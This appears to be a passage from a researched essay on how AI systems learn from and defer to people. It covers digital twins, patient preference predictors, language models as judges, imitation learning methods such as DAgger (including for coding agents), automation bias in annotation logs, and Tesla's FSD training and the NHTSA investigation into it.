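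The twins had limited value even as a substitute for a survey. Their average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues calculate is roughly the error expected from asking ten people.

Park and colleagues checked for several of these distortions in their 2026 revision. Most of them, including the lack of variety, were about half as large in twins given both interviews and survey answers as in demographic twins. The twins given both agreed with their own person on 73% of answers and with a model with no personal information on 64%, so they were now more like the individual than the generic model. They were still too rational in the economic games.

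A better model may explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it, since Peng and colleagues had also tried newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro without beating GPT-4.1. The questions differed too. Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes on subjects close to those that the participants had already discussed, while Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. A decision that someone would want to hand to a twin is more likely to be of the second kind. (Three of the authors of the Park study have since founded a company that develops such simulations, although they collected the data before then.)

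### Predicting the wishes of a patient who cannot speak

A model that predicts a particular person's choices is arguably most useful when no one can ask that person. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe a 26-year-old woman who suffered severe brain damage after her heart stopped. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no written instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

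When a patient cannot make her own medical decisions, relatives in many countries are expected to use substituted judgment, which means choosing what she would choose if she could. Earp and colleagues cite research in which relatives did this only slightly better than chance, and many found the responsibility distressing. An earlier proposal by the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler was to survey the public about hypothetical treatments and predict a patient's wishes from her age, sex and similar facts. Critics objected that this treats her as a member of a group. Earp and colleagues therefore propose to fine-tune a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records, social media posts and recorded conversations with doctors. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide and how sure she would be.

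Nobody had completed and tested a full version when the group answered its critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). The group draws encouragement from other researchers' prototype, which was up to 70.6% accurate and which its developers consider at least as good as typical relatives. However, the prototype learned from a survey of 1,811 Swiss participants, according to *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, so it resembles Rid and Wendler's idea more than a model trained on one patient's correspondence.

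Earp and colleagues also write that a predictor with "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most relatives. But their 85% is the normalised figure from the study of 1,052 Americans. If people repeat their own answers about 80% of the time, it corresponds to 68% of answers right, which is no better than the Swiss prototype. Marchegiani (2026), who criticises them in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, likewise treats an 84% figure from the same research as the share of preferences the model got right. Neither percentage is much of a guide to how well a model would predict choices about tube feeding, because questions about politics and religion differ in difficulty from questions about treatment.

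Marchegiani's main objection is a dilemma. If S once wrote about life support, her family and doctors should read what she wrote, with its date and context, instead of a model's paraphrase. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will rely on patterns from its general training, and so on data about groups, which the personal version was meant to avoid. Its answer will still sound like her. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find S's relevant statements and quote them word for word, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment.

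The dilemma leaves out the cases in between. Park and colleagues' transcripts seldom contained an answer, but often contained enough to infer one, and a model might similarly infer something from S's remarks about independence, religion or her grandmother's last year. Still, a search tool could show those remarks to people who knew her and let them draw the inference. In Earp and colleagues' example, their predictor might offer an email in which a man reacts to a friend's father's stroke by saying he would never want to live like that. The family would need to see that email, but they would hardly need a prediction as well.

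Other critics worry that an exhausted family would find it hard to resist a definite answer from a computer, or that relatives who disagreed with it would have to justify themselves. Earp and colleagues reply that using the system would be optional and that doctors and relatives would remain responsible. This is less reassuring when the relatives already disagree, as S's do, because whichever side agrees with the prediction has a reason to insist on it.

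### Why nobody can check the prediction

Researchers usually test a predictor by comparing its guesses with healthy people's answers to hypothetical cases, but those people may choose differently once they are ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A project using data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, is trying to test predictions on actual patients, but according to *Should an AI copy of you help decide*, its researcher can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. This is the selective labels problem again, because the patients who recover are unlikely to be typical.

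People also disagree about what a correct prediction would be. Suppose a patient wanted to live but feared needles so much that he would have refused a drip. Earp and colleagues say that the predictor should recommend the drip, because it ought to follow his deeper values rather than every choice he would actually make. The predictor would then no longer be predicting his decision, and a test against people's stated choices would count the recommendation as an error. Even with a model trained on his emails, someone has to judge which of his choices express his values.

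### How a good average can fail one patient

Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with the same condition would want doctors to stop tube feeding and 20 would want it to continue. A predictor that always answers "stop" is right 80% of the time but wrong about all 20 patients who would want to continue. Relatives who are right 70% of the time in both groups make 30 errors instead of 20, but they are right about 14 of those 20 patients.

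The predictor is more accurate on average, even though it gives families no information about their own relative. Its errors are also worse, because doctors can stop treatment later but cannot reverse a death. This is an extreme case, but the twins in Peng and colleagues' study showed a similar tendency, with answers that clustered around the generic one. People with unusual preferences are most at risk, and they would also benefit most from a personal predictor.

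An accuracy figure for the whole group cannot show how often the model is wrong about patients who want the less common option, so developers would have to report those errors separately. They would also have to show that the model's stated confidence falls when it has little evidence about a person. Earp and colleagues accept that language models can sound confident regardless of the evidence, and they want the predictor to report its uncertainty.

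### A language model on the bench

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested whether GPT-4o would decide an appeal the same way human judges had. They reused an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges ruled on a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Comparing decisions across the four resulting versions of the case shows which factor affected the rulings.

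Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings but sympathy did not, the opposite of the pattern among the judges. Posner and Saran tried prompts meant to make the model rule more like a human judge, but these failed. They had not trained it on any judge's past rulings, so the experiment shows only that a general-purpose model does not automatically rule like human judges.

The comparison does not show whether the judges or the machine ruled better. The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes a column suggesting that the judges are either fallible or wiser than the machine. Their response to sympathy could be a bias or an insight missing from the formal rules. To tell which, we would need a correct answer to compare the rulings with, and an appeal has none that everyone accepts.

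*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. This may make sentencing fairer, because a sentence should depend on the crime and not on which judge hears the case. But the same lack of variety is a defect in a digital twin. A model meant to predict what a particular patient would want has to preserve the differences between patients.

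### Asking while it is possible

If doctors stopped S's feeding because a model predicted that she would want them to, they would be acting on an answer that nobody had given. S may never have considered tube feeding. The program used on applicants to St George's was at least based on selectors' decisions about other applicants. S's husband may be wrong about her wishes, but the doctors can ask him when she said something, whether she was joking and how sure he is, and he can admit that he does not know. A model can also produce reasons for its answer, but those reasons would not come from having heard her speak.

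Relatives therefore have a role even if their guesses are poor, but patients may value that role less than families assume. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often do not know what patients want. However, the patients were not comparing their relatives with a language model.

It is better to compare the predictor with asking S before she fell ill. Earp and colleagues suggest that an automated interviewer could question people at length about their medical values and build a twin from the transcript. But anyone willing to sit through that interview could simply say what treatment they would want, and one critic objects that the predictor bypasses this "simple hammer". Earp and colleagues answer that doctors have promoted advance directives (written instructions for this situation)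 for decades with little success. Most people never complete one, and those who do often fail to foresee the situation that arises. This is a fair reply, but a predictor that depends on long questionnaires would face the same reluctance.

Some of their critics suggested combining the two by having the model draft an advance directive from the person's records while the person can still read it, correct it and discuss it with their family. The prediction then only has to be good enough to start from, because the person catches the errors. Posner and Saran did something comparable with a summary of their experiment, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). Claude wrote the summary, and Posner and Saran, who could have changed any of it, edited it lightly and published it with a note saying so.

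## Imitation learners that drift and learners that ask: the DAgger experiments

Unlike the admissions program at St George's, a program that steers a car affects the situations it faces next. If it turns slightly too far, the next camera image shows the car nearer the edge of the road, and the program may soon face situations that its training examples did not cover. Robotics researchers' best-known remedy is to ask the expert what the program should have done.

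### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to build such a program is behavioural cloning. An expert performs the task while a computer records each situation, or state, and the action the expert takes in it. Developers then fit a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, to predict the expert's actions as accurately as possible. Goldberg fitted formulas to his clinicians' ratings in much the same way, but the formulas' predictions were not used to carry out actions.

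The recordings contain only states that the expert reached. A good driver seldom drifts towards the kerb, so the recordings seldom show how to steer away from it. A clone that drifts there through a small error has few examples to follow and will probably make a larger error, which takes it further from anything in the recordings. The usual accuracy test does not reveal this compounding error, because its examples also come from the expert's driving.

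### What one mistake can cost

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare two guarantees about how much worse than the expert an imitator can be. Suppose that a task lasts T steps and that each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the car is off the road. If a clone disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, its total cost can exceed the expert's by up to:

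T²ε

The chance of at least one disagreement during the run is at most Tε, and a clone that never recovers can then lose up to 1 on each of T steps, so the expected loss from disagreements is at most T²ε.

The second guarantee applies to a policy that disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the policy itself visits. Its extra cost is at most:

uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small on a wide, empty road, where the expert can steer back. On a cliff road, one wrong turn can ruin the rest of the run, so u can be as large as T, and the second guarantee is no better than the first.

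With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the limit is 100² × 0.001 = 10 for the clone and 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 for the other policy. If the task is twice as long, the limits rise to 40 and 0.2.

This comparison slightly overstates cloning's disadvantage. The 10 is an upper limit, and even a clone that loses 1 on every step from its first mistake onwards would lose only about 5 on average, because the first mistake often comes late in the run. The two values of ε also refer to different states, and 0.001 is easier to reach in the states an expert driver visits than in the more difficult ones where a learner ends up. But even if the error rate in the learner's states were ten times higher, the second limit would be 1, still far below 10.

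### How DAgger works

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), to reduce errors in the states that the learner itself visits. It has five steps:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task by itself, mistakes included.
3. For every state the policy reached, the expert gives the action they would have taken there.
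4. The developers add these answers to all the earlier ones.
5. They train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, they keep whichever policy did best in validation.

In step 3, the policy stays in control, and the expert's answer goes only into the training data. In a variant, the expert controls some of the steps in early rounds, because a poor first policy can spend most of its time in states that a better one would never reach. DAgger's guarantee adds a constant to uTε and requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT.

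DAgger therefore consults a person and records the answers to build an imitator, and the finished policy consults nobody. DAgger collects an answer for every state the policy reaches, unlike the insurer that retrains its system on its clerks' answers. The insurer's program asks only about claims it registers as doubtful, so it collects no answers about claims on which it was confident and wrong.

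### The racing game and the platform game

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. If the kart is steered badly, it falls off and the game puts it back in the middle of the track. A human expert supplied the correct steering as a joystick position between −1 and 1. The learner set the steering five times a second, using a weighted sum of the colour values in a shrunken game image.

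Behavioural cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps. The laps were nearly identical, so the learner could not use the extra ones to learn how to recover from its own mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training and never did after 15. With an earlier method that mixes the policies from successive rounds, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. Each round used one lap, or about 1,000 examples, so all 20 rounds required little more than an hour of the expert's steering. However, the expert had to steer with a joystick that did not control the kart.

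The second game was Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact consequences of each move, so it could answer any number of questions. The learner had only features of the recent screen images and its own recent actions. The clone often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings never showed what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger's learners got stuck too, but they received the planner's answers for those states and learned to jump free.

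Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The learner travelled an average of 2,980 units when it had full control after the first round, and 3,030 when the planner controlled a share of the steps that halved each round. Both averages are well short of a typical stage. This may be partly because the planner, like the clerk who listened for hesitation on the telephone, acted on information the learner did not have.

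DAgger helped less where earlier outputs had less influence on later inputs. In a handwriting test, a program read words one letter at a time and could use its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. It got 82% of letters right without using the previous letter, 83.6% when trained with the previous letter always correct, and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess changed only one small part of the next input, because the image of the next letter stayed the same.

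### When cloning needs no help

For more than a decade, the T² penalty was the standard argument for asking the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that careful training can avoid it in some cases. They train the clone with log loss, which is larger the less probability the policy gave to the expert's action. They find that the chance of the clone departing from the expert anywhere in a run need not grow with the length of the run. If 1% of 100-step runs contain a departure, the average penalty is at most 1% of 100, or 1, however early the departures come. The penalty then grows in proportion to T, as it does for DAgger when mistakes are recoverable, and without further assumptions asking the expert cannot improve on this.

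The result holds only if the expert always does the same thing in the same state, a single rule covers the whole task, and the candidate policies include the expert's own. If the expert acts partly at random, the T² penalty returns in general, though it disappears under a condition similar to a small u. Goldberg's clinicians were inconsistent, as most people are, so the favourable case probably fits machine teachers better than human ones. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task, but the experts were themselves trained programs. Foster and colleagues also think asking probably helps in practice, for reasons current theory is too coarse to capture.

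The problem is worse for actions on a continuous scale. A clone can match a button press exactly but a steering angle only approximately. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for some such tasks, a clone's error in use is exponentially larger than its error on the expert's recordings. The proof covers any method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth policy with at most simple random noise. An error that grows by 10% a step, for example, becomes about 14,000 times larger over 100 steps.

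This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two hypothetical machines, each with its own expert. The learner cannot tell the machines apart from the recordings, and the corrections that steady one upset the other. Sending no commands would be safe for both machines but would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a task, sending no commands caused larger errors at first than any of the learned policies, but smaller ones in the end.

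Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways around the problem. A policy can commit to several actions before it looks at the state again, which robotics researchers call action chunking. Developers can also use diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, or collect demonstrations that cover a wider range of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and wider demonstrations as remedies, and considers Foster and colleagues' assumptions a poor fit for continuous control. But Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential result describes the worst case. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, and its clone did not get worse on longer tasks.

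Simchowitz and colleagues prove, however, that if the system may be unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential error. The learner must then try out actions or have access to the expert. This matters for any learner that controls movement, including commercial driving software trained on human drivers.

### An imitator that asks less over time

DAgger separates training from use and relies on being able to start again, as the game did each time the kart fell off the track. Some tasks allow only one attempt. A program that imitates a sales representative cannot restart a relationship with a client after sending a bad email. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator for such tasks that learns while it works and asks the person when it is uncertain.

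The program keeps many candidate models of the person and weights each one by how well it has predicted the person's choices so far. It considers only the models whose weight meets a threshold set by a number α. It chooses each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program asks the person instead.

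Suppose that two models remain. One gives a 70% chance that the person would choose restaurant A and a 30% chance for restaurant B, while the other gives 50% for each. The program uses the lower figure for each restaurant, so it chooses A 50% of the time, chooses B 30% of the time and asks the person the remaining 20%. If both models gave 50% for each, it would never ask. It would be unsure of the next choice only because the person's choices vary, and the models would already agree on how much. Many systems refer a case to a person whenever their confidence is low, so they would keep asking here without learning much from the answers.

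Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented travel agent who picks restaurant features for three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Its questions amounted to 1.5% of the time steps but about 4% of the client requests, because most steps involved no request.

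Cohen and colleagues also prove that events that are very unlikely when the person acts remain unlikely when the imitator acts, and that asking becomes rarer over time, though the proof gives little idea of how soon. It limits the sum, over all time steps, of the cubed probability of asking, but with the α used in the example that limit exceeds 10⁴². The evidence that asking soon becomes infrequent therefore comes from the simulation, where the person behaved exactly like one of the candidate models. The proofs make the same assumption, which they concede is often unrealistic. If every model is wrong about a client in the same way, the models will agree and the program will not ask.

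This imitator starts by consulting a person and gradually shifts to imitating them, much like the insurer that defers to its clerks a little less each year. But it asks fewer questions only as its models of the person come to agree, not to cut staffing costs.

### Correcting language-model agents

A language model that repairs software works in many turns. It searches files, edits code and runs tests, and the record of each turn becomes part of the input for the next. If it starts in the wrong file, it can spend the rest of the session there. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured this drift by comparing a student model's sessions with those of the expert model it had learned to imitate. The sessions became slightly more alike until about turn 10, then diverged sharply until turn 30 and more slowly after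 that.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied DAgger to language-model agents, with a larger language model as the teacher instead of a person. At each turn, a random draw decided whether the student or the teacher acted, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The teacher also gave the action it would take in every state they reached, and the student trained on those actions. The researchers then tested two students, with 4 and 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 466 real software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified.

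| Training | Problems solved, smaller student | Problems solved, larger student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Cloning the teacher's successful sessions | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone, teacher scores each word it produces | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The smaller student solved about 20 more problems when trained with DAgger than with cloning, and the larger student solved about 30 more. A separate measurement on the smaller student supports the explanation that DAgger helps by reducing drift. Li and colleagues let the student work alone and measured how far its choices differed from the teacher's in the states it reached. As training continued, the difference shrank and then grew again with cloning, but shrank and stayed low with DAgger.

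Lauffer and colleagues used a simpler scheme in which the student starts a session and the expert takes over at a random turn and finishes it. In one session, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, which the expert then found and fixed. A 32-billion-parameter student initially solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified. It reached 36.0% after training on 3,000 complete expert sessions, and 40.0% when 961 takeover sessions replaced about a third of the expert sessions.

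In these takeover sessions, the student trained only on the expert's turns. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained it on its own turns, its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, losing nearly all the improvement. Every session in the training set had ended in a successful repair, so selecting successful sessions was not enough to make the student's own turns good examples. A smaller student scored 17% either way on a different set of problems, SWE-bench Lite, so training on the student's own turns does not always lower the score.

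Lauffer and colleagues suggest that human experts could take over in the same way. Neither study tried this. The cost of experts' time is a likely obstacle, because sessions can last 80 turns and DAgger needs an answer for each turn.

### How a log of human answers goes wrong

Lauffer and colleagues could leave out the student's turns because they knew which turns were the student's. An organisation that retrains on its reviewers' decisions may not be able to leave out the machine's answers. If the reviewers see the machine's suggestion before they answer, they will sometimes repeat it, but every answer will be logged as a person's.

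*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment on this with 410 paid annotators, who supplied more than 7,000 labels on subjective tasks. The annotators who saw a language model's suggestions were no faster than the others, but they were more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers tested the model against these labels, which its own suggestions had influenced, its scores rose sharply. For some labels, its F1 score rose by as much as 0.56. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives it finds.

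The experiment did not retrain the model, but the claims desk example shows what could happen if it had. Suppose the insurer's program wrongly refuses every claim of a certain kind, and 100 such claims arrive. A clerk who reads one of these claims approves it, as they should, 80% of the time. But the clerk sees the program's refusal first and, being busy, accepts it on half the claims without reading them. The clerk approves 40 of the other 50 claims and refuses 10, so the log contains 60 refusals and 40 approvals.

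A new model that learns the most common answer for this kind of claim will keep refusing it. If the clerk had read all 100 claims without seeing the suggestion, the log would have contained 80 approvals, and the same training would have corrected the error. The clerk's judgement is equally good in both cases, but 50 of the 60 refusals are the program's own mistake, and retraining counts them as 50 separate human decisions. For approvals to outnumber refusals, the clerk would have to read more than 62.5% of the claims. The insurer would get little warning, because the old program would score 60% when tested against this log, even though it always gets these claims wrong.

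The clerk could avoid this by answering before seeing the suggestion, which is also the order researchers need to measure automation bias. If the log keeps both answers, the clerk can change their mind without spoiling the record. In the annotation experiment, suggestions did not save time. An insurer that still expects them to could hide the suggestion on a random sample of claims and test its program only on those.

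For training, the log should also record whether the person had seen a suggestion, since the suggestion may have influenced their choice. Cohen and colleagues' imitator similarly records who chose each action, and updates its models only on the person's choices. DAgger avoids the problem because the expert says what to do next without having to accept or reject the policy's proposal. Approval logs in software development are harder to correct, since a click on "approve" does not show what the developer would have written unprompted.

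## Tesla's driving software, trained on human drivers and supervised by one

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, learned to drive by imitating people. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions on public roads, while the person in the driver's seat watches and takes over when necessary. According to *Article 39*, which Tesla prepared as evidence for European regulators, owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with it. FSD relies on human judgement in both its training and its supervision, but it does not stop at a difficult junction to ask the driver what to do, and it carries on if an attentive driver does nothing.

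### From written rules to graded clips

For years, Tesla's engineers wrote the rules of driving by hand. The software identified lane markings, traffic lights and pedestrians in the camera images, and hundreds of thousands of lines of code then applied rules such as stopping at a red light. In his biography *Elon Musk* (2023), which Greenspun quotes on his blog, Walter Isaacson describes how this began to change. A Tesla engineer named Shroff explained that the planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, would supplement its rules with a neural network that had learned from millions of examples of human driving.

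By early 2023, the project had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. The network did not work well until it had trained on at least a million clips, and it worked very well after about a million and a half. Tesla could collect that many clips because it had almost two million cars on the road.

A network that copied all of this driving would presumably be about as good as the average Tesla owner. Shroff said Tesla's network would be better, because the company used only clips in which the driver had handled the situation well. Human graders, many in Buffalo, New York, watched and marked the videos. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver" would do.

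This filtering changes whom the network imitates. For any situation, the mix of actions in the training clips is:

share of action *a* ∝ *p*(*a*) × *g*(*a*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of drivers who take action *a* in that situation, *g*(*a*) is the share of those clips that the graders approve, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Without grading, the network would learn *p* alone. With grading, it combines approved behaviour from different drivers, such as one owner's careful merges and another's smooth turns, and may drive like none of them. The graders in Buffalo only watch the clips, but they influence the car's behaviour as much as the drivers do.

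Grading should remove lapses that graders can see, such as late braking, but is less likely to remove habits that graders share with drivers.

Graders judge what a driver did, but nobody does the job of the expert in DAgger, which is to tell the network what it should have done in a situation that its own mistake created. Strict grading might make compounding error worse by removing clips in which a driver drifts and then recovers. Tesla says its training clips include critical situations that most drivers never face, which would help if enough of those clips show recoveries.

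### A stop sign on an empty street

US traffic law requires a full stop at a stop sign, but many drivers slow to walking pace, look and carry on. Suppose Tesla has 1,000 clips of cars reaching a stop sign on an empty street, and 900 of the drivers roll through while 100 stop. The graders approve every full stop. The table shows how the set of training clips depends on how the graders treat the 900 rolling stops.

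| Rolling clips approved | Rolling clips kept | Full stops kept | Share that roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Half | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| One in nine | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| One in 90 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| None | 0 | 100 | 0% |

Graders who rejected half of the rolling stops would barely change the mix. A network that always chose the most common action would still roll through every time, which is worse than the drivers it copied. The graders would have to reject more than eight in nine rolling stops before full stops became the majority. They might not be that strict if they are looking for a five-star Uber driver, since few passengers would deduct a star for a gentle roll through an empty junction.

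Rejecting every rolling stop also has a drawback, because it discards 90% of the clips. On busier streets, the drivers who do stop may be stopping for someone about to cross. A network trained on those clips could learn to stop for pedestrians and ignore the sign.

Tesla's best-known trouble with stop signs came from behaviour its engineers had deliberately programmed. In early 2022, before it had put a learned planner in customers' cars, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 vehicles because a feature in a test version of FSD let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The feature worked only where speed limits were low and the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla could end the behaviour by switching the feature off in a software update. If a network had learned the habit from drivers, there would be no such switch, and Tesla would have to change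 the training clips, penalise rolling during training or add a written rule that overrides the network.

### What Tesla says about the training now

In its evidence for European regulators, Tesla says that the network at the core of FSD learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". It calls an understanding of traffic rules and signals one of the "natural emergent properties" of this learning, meaning that FSD should stop at stop signs because good drivers do. Tesla argues that such a system cannot fit regulations written for predictable, rule-based software.

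Tesla does not mention in its explanation reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score instead of from examples. But the explanation is a short description for regulators and does not rule out a later training stage that uses a score.

Tesla also openly asks European regulators to let FSD exceed the speed limit it has detected when the surrounding traffic does. To support this, it examined 708 random samples of European driving in which FSD was over the limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was no faster than the median of the traffic around it. Matching the traffic may well be safer than obstructing it. However, the test compares FSD with other drivers, so a violation that most of them commit does not count against it. St George's had the same problem when it tested its admissions program against the panel's gradings.

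### Waymo's test of imitation with a penalty for danger

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had already tested whether a score could correct the weaknesses of imitation. They trained driving programs on more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded in San Francisco and tested them on short simulated scenes. A program failed a scene if its car collided with anything or left the road. Another model had ranked the scenes by how likely Waymo's own planner was to crash or nearly crash in them.

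The score deducted points when the car came within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge. The combined program learned to maximise:

expected score + λ × log-probability of the human drivers' actions

λ sets the weight given to imitation. The program has many human examples to follow in ordinary traffic but few in rare situations, where it learns mostly from the score.

Lu and colleagues compared this program with behavioural cloning, with reinforcement learning alone, and with a stronger imitator that trains by driving in the simulator, where its actions affect what happens next. The table gives the failure rates of the versions trained on the hardest 10% of scenes.

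| Program | Hardest 1% of scenes | All scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitator that practises | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined program failed 38% less often than the better imitator. Across all scenes, the imitator failed slightly less often, but the difference could be due to chance. The combined program also covered less distance, which may explain part of its safety. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made it go much further without many more failures.

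Other road users in the simulator repeated their recorded movements and could not brake for the program's car. In a sample of 40 of the combined program's failures, 15 were collisions in which another road user hit its car because the car had departed from the recording, compared with six out of 40 for the imitator. The combined program may therefore be safer among real drivers, who would react, than its failure rate suggests.

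This remedy would not have fixed the stop-sign problem, because the score contained no penalty for breaking traffic rules. The program learned those rules only by imitation. A car that rolled through an empty junction would have passed the test used by Lu and colleagues, who suggest adding traffic rules to the score in future.

### The investigation into traffic violations

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into traffic violations by FSD on 7 October 2025. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the investigation, PE25012, covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. It began with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody.

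Most of the reports describe cars running red lights, moving into lanes of oncoming traffic, or trying to enter roads the wrong way. Some of the cars that ran red lights had first come to a complete stop. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem. Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do.

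By December, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and four media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) calls them allegations and asks Tesla to explain the causes. Neither document attributes the violations to imitation, and other explanations are possible. Some complaints allege that FSD failed to detect or display the correct state of a traffic light, which would be a different fault from copying drivers who ignore red lights.

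The same caution applies to a fatal crash at a stop sign. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Model 3 killed 82-year-old Stephen Field in Buena Vista, New Jersey, while its driver assistance was on. That assistance could have been FSD or Tesla's older, simpler Autopilot, so the crash is not evidence of a learned habit.

NHTSA has not announced a result. It first asked for Tesla's answers by 19 January 2026, but its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave the company until 17 April to finish its account of the individual crashes. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published in October 2026, lists the opening of the investigation but no conclusion. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a separate FSD investigation into how the system copes with glare, dust and other causes of poor visibility.

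### The owner as supervisor

FSD is a Level 2 system on the engineering scale for driving automation, so the driver must supervise it at all times. Tesla points out that the level describes who is responsible, not how capable the software is. The software could therefore become much better at driving while the owner remained just as responsible. An owner supervises alone, whereas Tesla's robotaxis also have remote operators.

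The network learned from clips of human drivers that graders had approved, but when it makes a mistake, the first person who has to deal with it is the one supervising from the driver's seat. NHTSA accepts that this person remains fully responsible for obeying traffic law, but it is investigating whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that supervision becomes impossible. It asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and for an assessment of whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

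Supervision is also difficult because errors are rare. On fixed routes in six European cities, FSD passed 99.2% of Tesla's junction tests, failing about one in 125. Tesla reports that none of the failures was critical to safety. A driver who has seen FSD handle 124 junctions properly has little reason to expect trouble at the next one.

Tesla monitors drivers with a camera in the cabin. If they look away for too long, the car warns them and eventually slows to a stop. However, Tesla has asked European regulators to let FSD begin manoeuvres, such as lane changes, even while it is warning the driver to pay attention. In support, it reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds of such a warning, though that is still nearly 13 million.

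The camera can also fail to detect that a driver has stopped supervising. According to Tesla's manual, cited by Digital Trends, the camera-based monitoring does not activate if sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of a California freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators have not confirmed this.

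Tesla's main safety evidence is that major collision rates are 40–69% lower with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic braking. The company acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, time of day or heavy traffic, and owners may choose to drive themselves in difficult conditions. The figures also measure the network and its supervisor together. This is a sensible way to judge the product, and Natarajan and colleagues would agree, but it does not show how often the network would have crashed without a person ready to take over.

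### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human supervisor of an automated system to the part of a car that buckles in a collision to protect the people inside. The supervisor, as the nearest person, takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

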